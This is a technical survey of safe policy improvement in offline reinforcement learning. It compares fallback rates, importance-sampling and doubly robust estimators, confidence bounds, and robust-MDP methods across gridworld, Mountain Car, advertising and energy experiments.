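In the gridworld, the program moves from the top left square to the bottom right one, loses one point per step, and has at most ten steps. The initial policy is hand-made, with a performance of 0.22. Thomas and colleagues chose the batch sizes only to limit computing time. For digital marketing, the advertising task, they enlarged the batches during the run so that the plot could reach the number of trajectories that the concentration inequality required.

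Thomas and colleagues also ran the single-test algorithm, without cross-validation, on fixed Mountain Car logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. The version using the concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but produced improvements with 900. They report, without plotting the result, that adding cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400. The t-test needed less data than the concentration inequality, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

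The log sizes are far apart, so these figures show only roughly when the first change occurred. The average improved at 900 trajectories, but some runs may still have kept the baseline policy. The range term of the concentration inequality made a change nearly impossible with 50 trajectories, but it can be as small as 0.03 with 400 and 0.01 with 900. That is probably why the first changes took hundreds of trajectories.

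With 200 trajectories and the t-test or the bootstrap, Daedalus2 reached a mean performance between 0.7 and 0.86, against about 0.6 for a single test on the same amount of data. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the trajectories Daedalus2 collects from a better policy after approving it, which give tighter bounds on policies that are better still. Daedalus2 probably also benefited from testing at 50, 100 and 150 trajectories as well as at 200, which gave each run four chances to make its first change instead of one.

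With the bootstrap, Daedalus2 could certify an improvement with as few as 50 trajectories, the number in the first round of Mountain Car. Cross-validation helped early in the runs, but Thomas and colleagues switched it off after the first policy change because keeping it on took much longer and made little difference.

The error rate in Mountain Car was above zero but below 0.6%. It can't be a share of the 100 runs, because a single run would be 1%, so it is presumably a share of individual tests. The error rate of zero in digital marketing is weak evidence because it comes from ten runs. If each run had a 26% chance of containing an error, all ten would still be error-free about 5% of the time.

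### The dissertation's rerun

Thomas repeated the three experiments with better estimators, which weight each step's reward using only the importance weights up to that step. He compared the concentration inequality with the bootstrap, each with and without cross-validation.

In the gridworld with 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy in any run. With 700 trajectories, all four versions improved the policy. At that size, cross-validation slightly hurt the bootstrap version, probably because it restricted the search when overfitting was no longer a problem, but it still helped the concentration-inequality version a great deal.

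In Mountain Car, the bootstrap test again improved the policy from 50 trajectories, while the test based on the concentration inequality needed hundreds. For digital marketing, Thomas writes that the bootstrap versions improved the policy with as few as 1,000 trajectories, but his plot starts at 10,000, so one of the numbers may be wrong. He collected 25,000 trajectories per round, roughly what a small company would record in a week.

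Advertising takes so much data partly because clicks are rare. Suppose each trajectory is one visit, with a return of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the baseline gets clicks on 0.3% of visits and the candidate on 0.4%. The candidate is a third better, but the gain is only 0.001, while the standard deviation of its return is 0.063. The formula for an 80% pass rate then gives about 24,600 test trajectories, or a log of about 30,800 in total, even if reweighting adds no noise.

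### What the results imply about the fallback rate

Neither the paper nor the dissertation plots the share of runs that ended in fallback. In a few cases, the share is clear from the text because the policy changed in none of the runs or in all of them. In others, the mean performance gives an upper bound on the share, since no run in Mountain Car can gain more than 0.8 over a baseline of 0.2.

| Task and algorithm | Trajectories | Version | Runs out of 100 that kept the initial policy |
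|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, single test | 50 | Concentration inequality | 100 |
| Gridworld, single test (dissertation) | 50 | All except bootstrap with cross-validation | 100 |
| Mountain Car, single test | 200 | t-test and bootstrap | At most about 50 |
| Mountain Car, Daedalus2 | 200 | t-test and bootstrap | At most about 37 for a mean of 0.7, or 17 for a mean of 0.86 |
| Mountain Car, single test (dissertation) | 5,000 | Concentration inequality and bootstrap | 0 |

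The concentration-inequality version never changed the policy in 100 runs on Mountain Car logs of 50 trajectories. If each run had probability p of changing the policy, the chance of seeing no change in 100 runs would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. So with 95% confidence, this version keeps the baseline policy on at least 97% of such logs. Thomas reports that his algorithms returned a policy in every run with 5,000 trajectories, so by the same calculation they keep the baseline on at most about 3% of logs that size.

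Between those two sizes, the rate falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero, but the published results don't show how quickly. For example, they don't show whether the concentration-inequality version changed the policy in most runs at 900 trajectories.

The missing rate also matters for interpreting the error rates, because δ limits errors as a share of all runs, including those that return no policy. Suppose a method falls back in 90 of 100 runs and returns a worse policy in 5 of the other 10. It has kept to its 5% limit, but half of the policies it returned were worse than the baseline. Thomas gives the extreme case of a safety bar higher than any policy can reach, where every policy that a safe algorithm returns falls below it. He concludes that it is wrong to say that a returned policy meets the bar with 95% confidence.

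### A method that promises a change

Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, has a stronger guarantee. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, the method will, with high probability, improve it. To achieve this, it fixes in advance how much data to collect before each change, while whether the 2015 method returns a policy depends on the data.

Conservative policy iteration needs a very large amount of data, which grows with the square of the horizon and, when the method chooses among a finite set of policies, with the square of the number of actions. Thomas and colleagues found that in their gridworld it needed more than the 1,400 trajectories their plot covered to make a single change, so its curve would be a flat line at the initial policy's performance. Thomas adds that the comparison is unfair because Kakade and Langford meant their analysis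 to show how the data requirement scales, not to give a procedure to follow. Their method also requires starting trajectories from chosen states, which a log of past visits doesn't allow.

The 2015 method also needed impractical amounts of data at first. Thomas's first experiments used ordinary importance sampling and Hoeffding's inequality, and it took millions of trajectories to get a decent lower bound in a problem with two states and two actions.

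### Later re-implementations

Other researchers have since written their own versions of the method, usually to compare it with a new one. The versions described here change the candidate search, the safety threshold or δ, so none is an exact replication, but they allow a rough check of the original results.

The closest result is in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, where Cohen, Yu and Wright compared their method with a single-candidate algorithm much like Daedalus2. They used the t-test with δ = 0.05 on a 4×4 gridworld with an extra diagonal move, and collected 40 trajectories per round. Their safety threshold rose as the policies improved, whereas Thomas and colleagues kept it fixed. The single-candidate algorithm took 22 rounds on average, or 880 trajectories, to certify one of the 64 optimal policies. In 5 of 50 runs, it never certified one.

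With 50 runs, a 10% failure rate could reflect a true rate of about 3% to 22%. The 10% is the share of runs that never certified an optimal policy. Some of those runs may have made several smaller improvements, so it is not a fallback rate. The 880 trajectories are still of the same order as the hundreds that Daedalus2 needed to come near the optimum in the dissertation's gridworld.

In Mountain Car, Cohen and his co-authors trained candidates with fitted Q-iteration, a standard learner that ignores the safety test. To get candidates through the test, they had to mix each new policy with 90% of the old one, and learning took significantly more rounds when they used less of the old policy. This supports Thomas and colleagues' decision to build the test into the search. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports the same obstacle in Mountain Car, where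 an importance-sampling test couldn't accept policies too different from the baseline.

The clearest agreement among the re-implementations is that the concentration inequality is conservative. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which extends state-wise fallback to several reward functions, compared it with the t-test, found its solutions very conservative and used the t-test for all experiments. Its implementation tests ten mixtures of a learned policy and the baseline, with the baseline's share ranging from 0% to 90%, and returns the baseline if none passes. Cho and colleagues also describe concentration inequalities as conservative and use a normal approximation for their test.

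Laroche and colleagues also rejected the concentration inequality as too conservative and the bootstrap as too slow. They kept the t-test and tried δ from 0.1 to 1 on their 5×5 gridworld. A δ of 0.9, or 10% confidence, gave the best compromise between mean performance and safety, and they used it in their main comparison.

At δ = 0.9, the t-test's margin changes sign because the 10th percentile of the t distribution is about −1.28. The "lower bound" becomes the average plus 1.28 standard errors, so a candidate can pass even if it looks somewhat worse than the baseline. The method was still more conservative than the unconstrained learner on small logs, and its policies remained well short of optimal on large ones. Laroche and colleagues tried no δ below 0.1, so their results don't show how often a test at 95% confidence would have kept the baseline in that gridworld.

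## What lowers the fallback rate of a test on the whole policy?

Raising δ lets more candidates pass the safety test, but only by allowing more errors. Other changes can lower the fallback rate without changing δ, and they act on different parts of the pass-rate formula, Φ(g√m/σ − z). A better estimator reduces the noise σ. Mixing the candidate with the baseline also reduces σ, but it shrinks the gain g. Giving the search more data raises g but leaves fewer test trajectories m. A tighter confidence bound reduces the extra margin that an exact guarantee requires over the t-test.

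### A less noisy estimator

Importance sampling uses only the recorded returns and their weights, which makes it noisier than it has to be. Suppose each session has one page. The baseline shows advertisement A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the candidate swaps the two. Sessions with A always return 0.1 and sessions with B always return 0.3, so the candidate's true performance is 0.26. Importance sampling turns every A session into 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 and every B session into 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The estimate then depends on how many visitors happened to see B, even though each advertisement always gives the same return.

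Doubly robust estimation removes much of this noise with a model that predicts the return of each action. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, apply it to one-step decisions such as choosing an advertisement. For each test session, the estimate is

r̂(x, π_c) + w × ( r − r̂(x, a) )

where x is what the site knows about the visitor, a is the recorded advertisement, r is the recorded return and w is the importance weight. The model's prediction for the recorded advertisement is r̂(x, a), and r̂(x, π_c) is its average prediction over the candidate's choices. The formula starts from the prediction and corrects it by the weighted amount by which the model was wrong.

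With a perfect model, every session in the example gives 0.26, so the estimate has no noise. Suppose instead that the model wrongly predicts 0.2 for B. It then predicts 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the candidate. Sessions with A give 0.18, and sessions with B give 0.18 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The average over the baseline's visitors is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.26, so the estimate is still right on average. Its standard deviation is 0.16, compared with 0.47 for importance sampling, and certifying the same gain takes less than an eighth of the data.

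The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right. A website that logs its own probabilities can therefore use a poor model without invalidating the safety test, although the estimate will be noisier than with a good model.

Jiang and Li extended the method to trajectories with many steps in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their estimator works backwards from the last step:

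D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × ( r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) )

Here ρ_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action at step t, γ is the discount on later rewards, and D is zero after the last step. Q̂ is the model's prediction of the return from taking an action and then following the candidate, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the candidate's action choices. D₁ is the estimate for the whole trajectory. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to importance sampling with step-by-step weights.

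The model Q̂ has to be fitted on data outside the test set, or the estimate becomes biased. A safety test needs no extra data for this, because Q̂ can be fitted on the same training set used to choose the candidate.

Jiang and Li show that an accurate Q̂ removes the noise from the baseline's random choice of actions, but not the noise from random rewards or next states. They also prove that when every history leads to its own state, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than theirs has with a perfect model. The method therefore helps more when returns are more predictable. If returns in the website example are clicks, with a 10% chance for A and 30% for B, a perfect model reduces the variance by about a quarter. At click rates of 0.3% and 0.4%, it reduces the variance by only about 0.3%, because nearly all the noise comes from who clicks, so an advertiser with rare clicks would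 see almost no change in the fallback rate.

Mountain Car is a much better case for the method, since the same action from the same position always moves the car the same way. Jiang and Li ran a safety test on it with trajectories of up to 100 steps and a baseline that chose among three actions at random. They fitted a model of the task to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the log, computed that model's best policy, and mixed it with the baseline at ten rates, from no baseline to 90%, which gave forty candidates. They scored each candidate on the data not used to fit its model, as V − Cσ, where V is the estimated performance, σ is here the standard error of that estimate, and C sets how cautious the test is. They then chose the candidate with the highest score, or kept the baseline if no score exceeded the baseline's performance.

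The doubly robust version gained far more over the baseline than importance sampling did, mainly because it could accept policies further from the baseline. The results are average gains, so they don't distinguish runs that kept the baseline from runs with small improvements.

Both estimators gained most at C = 0, which removes the margin altogether. This doesn't justify dropping the margin, because the candidates were mostly good and accepting more of them nearly always helped. To check that the doubly robust version didn't simply accept bad policies more often, Jiang and Li ran a parallel experiment that searched for the worst policy instead of the best. Lower values of C then made both versions less safe, and with 5,000 trajectories the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same C. Neither experiment shows that the error rate stays below a chosen δ, because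 the test uses a normal approximation and makes no correction for choosing among forty candidates.

Another way to cut the noise is to leave some steps out of the importance weight. In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, Bossens and Thomas (2022) drop the ratios for states where the choice of action hardly affects the return. If each of twenty steps can contribute a ratio of 2, the largest weight is about a million, and dropping twelve of those steps lowers it to 256. Their estimators were more accurate than the standard versions in four test problems. But dropping a state that matters biases the estimate, and more data doesn't remove the bias. With an upward bias, a safety test could approve worse policies more often than δ allows.

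### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

Thomas and colleagues mix the learned policy with the baseline during their search to prevent overfitting, and this also makes the test easier to pass. For example, in a task with ten steps and two actions, the baseline might pick each action with probability 0.5 while the learned policy always picks the first. A mixture with share α of the learned policy then picks the first action with probability (1 + α)/2. The average squared weight is 1 + α² for one step and (1 + α²)¹⁰ for the trajectory.

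Suppose each choice of the first action earns 0.1, so the baseline's performance is 0.5 and the mixture's is 0.5 + α/2. The formula for an 80% pass rate, with δ = 0.05, then gives roughly:

| Share of the learned policy (α) | Average squared weight | Gain | Test trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 25,300 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 0.25 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 300 |

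At α = 0.2, the site gives up four fifths of the gain and needs about a hundredth of the data. Lowering α further is counterproductive because the weights are already close to 1, so they barely change while the gain keeps shrinking. The best α is larger when the log is larger. With 250 test trajectories, a site could hope to certify at most about α = 0.2, but with 1,000 it could use α = 0.5 and gain two and a half times as much.

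The benefit of mixing depends on partial changes earning partial rewards. In the example from Guo and colleagues, the only reward is 1 for choosing the first action at all ten steps. The full candidate needed about 4,400 test trajectories for an 80% chance that three of them matched its choices. Mixing with α = 0.5 gives up nearly the whole gain, lowering performance from 1 to 0.056, and the test still needs three matches, which again takes about 4,400 trajectories. With α = 0.2, it takes about 6,900.

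Long trajectories need a much larger share of the baseline in the mixture. In the Mountain Car experiment of Jiang and Li, the baseline picks randomly among three actions. If the learned policy always picks one of them and has a share α of the mixture, the average squared importance ratio is 1 + 2α² per step. Over 100 steps, this is about 7 when α is 0.1 and about 2,200 when α is 0.2. Importance sampling could hardly have accepted a mixture with much less than 90% of the baseline.

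### How much data to hold back for the test

Thomas and colleagues gave the search only a fifth of the log. If a log has 500 trajectories and σ is 1, a larger share weakens the test as follows:

| Share used for the search | Test trajectories | Fallback rate if the gain stays at 0.1 | Gain needed to keep the rate at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 36% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 300 | 47% | 0.115 |
| 60% | 200 | 59% | 0.14 |
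| 80% | 100 | 74% | 0.20 |

Doubling the training set from 100 to 200 trajectories lowers the fallback rate if it raises the candidate's gain by more than about 15%. That seems likely on a small log, where the search often picks a policy that was just lucky. Going from 300 to 400 requires a 41% larger gain, and by then the search has probably found most of the improvement it will find. A fifth of the data may well be too little for the search on small logs, but this conclusion comes from arithmetic, not an experiment.

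Experiments that vary only this share are hard to find. Jiang and Li tried the four shares in the table but kept whichever candidate scored highest, and they don't report which share produced it. They did vary a different split, dividing 5,000 evaluation trajectories between fitting Q̂ and computing the estimate. The error was lowest at some intermediate split, where the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than importance sampling on all the data. They also avoided choosing a split by fitting Q̂ on each half, computing the estimate on the other half and averaging the two results. A safety test can't directly use this method in its search, because searching each half would produce a different candidate.

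Testing several candidates on the same data also increases how much data each one needs. To keep δ at 0.05 for forty candidates, a site can test each at 0.05/40, which raises z from 1.645 to 3.02. A given candidate then needs 2.4 times as much data for an 80% chance of passing. With three candidates, each needs 1.4 times as much.

If the site fixes its candidate policies before collecting the log, it doesn't need a training set to search for them. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies such a case, where a language model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks one. The candidates are a fixed list of values for N. The method computes lower bounds on the gain that hold for the whole list at once, and it falls back to N = 1, the existing policy, if none is positive. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so with a limited log the error rate may exceed δ.

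A bound that holds for every policy at once makes the split unnecessary even when there is a search. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) prove such a bound for one-step decisions in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*. They subtract a penalty that grows with the candidate's distance from a reference policy, which must be fixed in advance and is usually the baseline. The penalty has a similar effect to mixing, since only large estimated gains justify a large change. Over 200 scenarios, the policies that maximised this bound achieved on average 37% of the largest possible improvement, of which 26 percentage points were certified. These averages don't show how many runs had no certified improvement, so they don't give a fallback rate.

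### Tighter bounds with an exact guarantee

Some newer bounds narrow the gap between the t-test and the concentration inequalities by treating the test as a series of bets. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* develops a version for nonnegative values with no upper limit, such as many weighted returns.

Suppose someone claims that the candidate's performance is at most M. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit of money and, after each test trajectory with weighted return X, multiplies it by

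(1 + λX) / (1 + λM)

where λ sets the size of the bets. If the claim is true, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the bets can't make money in the long run. The probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. When it reaches 20, we can reject the claim with 95% confidence. The lower bound is the largest M that the data reject.

With M = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the gambler loses 2% of the money on a weighted return of zero and nearly doubles it on a return of 10. Very large returns therefore help, but only in proportion to their logarithm, and the largest possible return need not be known.

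If λ stays constant, the bound has a closed form:

( exp( average of ln(1 + λX) − ln(1/δ)/m ) − 1 ) / λ

This is the bound that Sakhi and colleagues reached by another route and call logarithmic smoothing. They prove it for one-step decisions and leave longer ones to future work. The argument above needs only independent, non-negative values, so it also covers the weighted returns of whole trajectories. Applied to the example with a gain of 0.1, σ = 1 and weighted returns of up to 10, it compares with the older bounds as follows:

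| Bound | Test trajectories for a 50% pass rate | Does the error limit δ hold exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 270 | No |
| Logarithmic smoothing, best λ | about 600 | Yes |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 1/√m | about 1,200 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2,100 | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 15,000 | Yes |

An exact guarantee needs a little over twice as much data as the t-test here, instead of eight times as much. The user has to choose λ without looking at the test data, and the setting that Sakhi and colleagues used in their evaluation experiments, 1/√m, doubles the amount of data needed.

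The logarithmic smoothing paper reports a similar saving in samples. Its experiment treated each predicted label in a classification dataset as an action and measured how far each bound was from the true performance. Logarithmic smoothing came within 21% of the true value with 1,024 samples, while an empirical Bernstein bound with truncated weights needed 8,192 samples to come within 20%. The closest competitor, which adds a constant to the baseline's probability in each weight, was only slightly worse than logarithmic smoothing. With 16,384 samples, it came within 4.1% of the true value, compared with 3.5% for logarithmic smoothing. These results are for one pair of policies, but logarithmic smoothing was also the tightest overall across about 500 other scenarios.

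Self-normalised weighting divides the weighted returns by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. This makes the estimate less noisy but biased, so a valid bound has to account for the bias. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived such a bound for one-step decisions in which exactly one action is right and earns 1. They compared several methods for choosing among three candidate policies. On artificial data with 5,000 observations, the method using their bound picked the best policy in every trial. A doubly robust estimate with an empirical Bernstein bound could not certify any policy at that size, and a simpler bound on the self-normalised estimate still could not with 20,000 observations.

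If a bound is uninformative, the test always falls back to the baseline. This was common on the eight real datasets that Kuzborskij and colleagues used, which had between 1,484 and 28,056 observations. The simpler self-normalised bound was uninformative on seven of them and the doubly robust bound on three. On two datasets, every bound, including their new one, was uninformative at δ = 0.01, so they raised δ to 0.05 there. The doubly robust failures show that a less noisy estimator doesn't prevent fallback when the bound is too loose.

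Kuzborskij and colleagues also measured how often the bounds exceeded the candidate's true performance, using 10,000 observations that carried as much information as about 655 drawn from the candidate. In 100 repetitions, none of the bounds with an exact guarantee did so at any δ, so all of them were stricter than necessary. Empirical likelihood, whose guarantee is only asymptotic, gave bounds very close to the true performance on average, but at small values of δ its bounds exceeded it more often than δ allows.

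The self-normalised bound did much worse in the later comparison by Sakhi and colleagues. With 512 samples it certified a performance of zero, and with 16,384 it was still 26% from the true value, looser than logarithmic smoothing was with 512. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the self-normalised bound, because its assumptions don't allow the noisy rewards used in that experiment, but a website's rewards would also be noisy.

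*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) presents a bound on the mean intended for samples of a few dozen values. The bound holds exactly for any sample size and any distribution on a known interval. It is never looser than Anderson's bound, which uses the whole distribution of observed values, and Anderson's is never looser than Hoeffding's for δ up to 0.5. Computing the new bound by simulation takes a few seconds for 50 values. In the paper's experiments, Student's t-test exceeded its error limit on small samples from two of three distributions, while the new bound stayed within it.

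They show the gains in plots of the average bound and don't give the sample savings as numbers, but the savings are easy to work out when every value is 0 or 1. In that case, a version of their bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact bound for proportions. With a click rate of 20% and no reweighting, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 3.5 times as many visitors as this bound to reach the same margin.

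The saving is probably much smaller for importance sampling. Phan and colleagues work with upper bounds, but a safety test requires a lower bound. Reversing the sign of the returns gives one, but it also turns the long upper tail of weighted returns into a long lower tail. The version of their bound built on Anderson's was clearly tighter than Anderson's on data with a long upper tail, but about the same on data with a long lower tail. It also reduces to Anderson's when the interval has no limit on the side of the long tail, and the largest possible weighted return is often so large that the limit has little effect. In the simplified Mountain Car task, Anderson's bound was less than half as high as the one from the truncated concentration inequality.

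Doubly robust values can be negative, as when the model predicts a click that doesn't happen. This makes it harder to combine the better estimators with the better bounds, because logarithmic smoothing doesn't allow negative values. Sakhi and colleagues list this as an open problem. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) avoids the problem for one-step decisions by truncating and rescaling the doubly robust values before computing the bound.

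Its bounds also hold at every sample size at once, so with probability 1 − δ the policy's true performance never falls below any of them. A site could therefore test the same candidate after every visitor and stop as soon as it passes, while keeping the total risk of error within δ, whereas Daedalus risks an error of up to δ in each round. The baseline may also change during data collection. However, the margin at any single sample size is wider than that of a bound designed for that size alone, so a site with one fixed log and a single test gains nothing from this property.

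## Why do worst-case model methods almost always keep the baseline policy?

Importance weights multiply at every step, so tests based on them need a lot of data for long trajectories. Worst-case model methods instead use the log to estimate how the environment responds to each action, and calculate from that model how any policy would perform. Because the model may be wrong, they consider every environment that is plausible given the log and accept a new policy only if it beats the baseline even under unfavourable assumptions.

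In practice, this test is even harder to pass than the ones based on importance sampling, because the set of plausible environments is very large unless the log is enormous, and because the standard test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case.

### Drawing a region around the estimated environment

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh) treats the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a website has 10 states and 4 advertisements, and it showed advertisement A to returning phone users 200 times. If 30 of those displays led to the product page, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.15. The algorithm estimates the probability of every next state for each state-action pair in the same way.

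It then draws an error region around the estimates. For state x and action a, the size of the region is

e(x, a) = √( (2 / N(x, a)) × ln( |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) )

where N(x, a) is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The error e limits the sum, over all next states, of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is within these limits for every state-action pair at once.

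For the website, with δ at 0.05, the formula gives e = 0.37. Moving probability from one next state to another changes two entries, so the true share of visitors who go on to the product page could differ from the estimate by up to half of e, or about 18 percentage points. The share could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 33%, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval for that one proportion would be about 10% to 21%.

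Part of the difference comes from the union over state-action pairs. The region has to be right for all 40 pairs at once, so each pair gets a fortieth of the allowed failure probability. The larger part comes from the factor 2^|X|. The total error depends on which next-state probabilities the data overestimate. With |X| states there are 2^|X| possible sets of overestimated probabilities, and the formula allows for a large error on every one.

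For a gridworld with 25 states and 4 actions, the logarithm is 24.9. The factor 2^25 contributes 17.3 of this, the 100 state-action pairs contribute 4.6, and δ = 0.05 contributes only 3.0. Reducing e to 0.1 takes about 5,000 visits to each pair. The general formula uses 2^25 because the reachable squares may be unknown. If each action is known to lead to only four particular squares, as is usual in a gridworld, 2^4 is enough and the number of visits falls to about 2,100.

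Two probability distributions differ by at most 2 in this measure. In the same gridworld, the formula gives a value above 2 for any state-action pair with fewer than 13 visits, so the region for that pair contains every possible distribution over next states. In the worst case, the action then always leads to the worst state.

### Worst case against best case

The standard algorithm first finds the policy with the highest worst-case performance over the region. This means solving a robust Markov decision process, which can be done efficiently because the worst transition probabilities can be found separately for each state and action. The algorithm returns this policy if its worst-case performance is above the baseline's best-case performance over the same region, and otherwise returns the baseline.

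This is safe because the true environment is somewhere in the region. But the two sides of the comparison can refer to different environments. Petrik and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a two-state example. In the first state, the log determines the transitions precisely, and the baseline makes a slightly bad choice. In the second, the baseline already makes the best choice, but the outcome is uncertain and could be very good or very bad. The optimal policy therefore differs from the baseline only in the first state.

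| | If the uncertain state turns out well | If it turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline policy | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy beats the baseline by 1 in both environments. The test rejects it because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, +10. To pass, a policy would have to gain more than 20 in the first state, the full range of the uncertain outcome in the second. If that outcome were ±100, it would have to gain more than 200. The algorithm can therefore miss an arbitrarily large improvement.

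The site would need more data about the second state, where it doesn't plan to change anything, because the first state's transitions are already known. Even the baseline fails this test against itself whenever its performance differs between plausible environments. The baseline's best case is also a stricter safety threshold than the single estimate that Thomas and colleagues used.

### Minimising the worst-case difference

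Like the test of Cho and colleagues, the remedy that Petrik and his co-authors propose works with the difference between the two policies. It chooses the policy π that solves

max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ]

where ξ is an environment in the region and ρ is performance. Both policies now face the same environment. In the example, the optimal policy has a worst-case difference of 1, so the method returns it.

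The best policy may need to choose actions at random. Suppose one change to the baseline gains 1 in environment A and nothing in environment B, while another gains nothing in A and 1 in B. Neither change guarantees an improvement, so a method restricted to fixed choices would keep the baseline. A policy that picks each change half the time gains 0.5 on average in each environment.

However, the method can still fall back to the baseline. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this kind of objective can't improve on a policy that is optimal in at least one plausible environment. No other policy does better in that environment, so the worst-case gain of every alternative is zero or less. When the log is small, the plausible environments often include one in which all the actions that the baseline rarely takes are bad, so the method keeps the baseline.

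The problem is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. Even finding the worst environment for a single policy is NP-hard. In the ordinary robust problem, the worst environment only has to make one policy do badly, so it can be found state by state. Here, one environment has to make the new policy do badly and the baseline do well, although both may pass through the same states. Petrik and his co-authors prove NP-hardness by showing that a solver for this problem could also solve Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

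The problem is easy when the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline then performs the same in every plausible environment and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust one. The approximate algorithm assumes this by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes, and it keeps the formula's error for all others.

The approximation sets the model's errors to zero for the baseline's actions, for two reasons. The log often comes from the baseline, so its actions have the most data, and errors in those transitions often affect the baseline and the new policy similarly and cancel. In the two-state example, the approximation returns the optimal policy. But the assumption isn't true in general, and the exact method's guarantee doesn't carry over to the approximation. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline takes every action with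 nonzero probability, as it did in all their experiments, the algorithm sets all the errors to zero and becomes an unconstrained learner.

Later offline learners use the same objective under the name "relative pessimism". *ARMOR* (2022) maximises the worst-case difference from a reference policy over all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, instead of over a region based on visit counts. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that methods maximising absolute worst-case performance improve on the existing policy only for certain settings of a tuning parameter, while relative pessimism does so for all settings under the paper's assumptions.

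### The grid and energy experiments

On two simulated problems, Petrik and his co-authors compared the unconstrained learner, the standard robust method, their approximate algorithm and a reward-adjusted method. The reward-adjusted method subtracts from each action's reward a penalty proportional to the action's error e, then solves the model as if it were exact. A policy's performance after the penalties is never higher than its worst-case performance over the region, so this method is at least as conservative as the robust one. It is faster to compute than the robust method, and it also requires a new policy to beat the baseline's best-case performance.

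The first problem represents customers' interactions with a website as a grid, with 12 columns for the stages of the interaction and 3 rows for customer states such as satisfaction. The baseline is the best policy for someone who ignores the rows. With 36 states and 4 actions, the error formula at 95% confidence excludes no outcomes until there are about 2,400 evenly spread transitions, and bringing the error down to 0.1 takes nearly a million.

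Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm performed much better than the other methods when there were few samples. It kept to the baseline where the error was large and changed only the actions it had enough data for. The unconstrained learner could be much worse than the baseline on small samples. Petrik and his co-authors describe the approximate algorithm's policies as reliably safe, but they plot only averages, so readers can't tell how many runs ended below the baseline or how often the robust method fell back to the baseline.

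A uniformly random policy generated the samples, so the log contained no extra data about the baseline's actions. The first justification for the approximation therefore doesn't apply here, and the approximation's good results must depend on errors that cancelled or were too small to matter.

The second problem is trading energy with a battery. The program observes the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price, and decides how much to buy or sell. The baseline uses a simplified model with 3 price levels instead of 10. The physics of the battery is known, so the only uncertainty is how prices move between the 10 levels. Each recorded step therefore adds to one of ten counts, rather than to one of about 1,000 if the program had to estimate transitions for every state-action pair, so the region shrinks much faster.

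The approximate algorithm had the best average improvement for most sample sizes. But each average covers only five runs, which is too few to show that a method is safe.

Price movements don't depend on what the program does, so the baseline and any new policy face the same prices. The standard test is most overcautious in cases like this because it compares the new policy under unfavourable prices with the baseline under favourable ones.

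### Always the baseline below 50,000 trajectories

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB, their state-wise method, with the robust and reward-adjusted methods on their 5×5 gridworld. The robust method always returned the baseline when the log had fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Changing δ made little difference across the ten values they tried between 0.05 and 1.

Raising δ from 0.05 to 1 gives up the guarantee entirely but makes the region only about 6% narrower, because nearly all of the region's size in the error formula comes from the number of states and state-action pairs. Raising δ therefore has almost no effect on the fallback rate in this method, whereas it reliably lowers the rate with the t-test.

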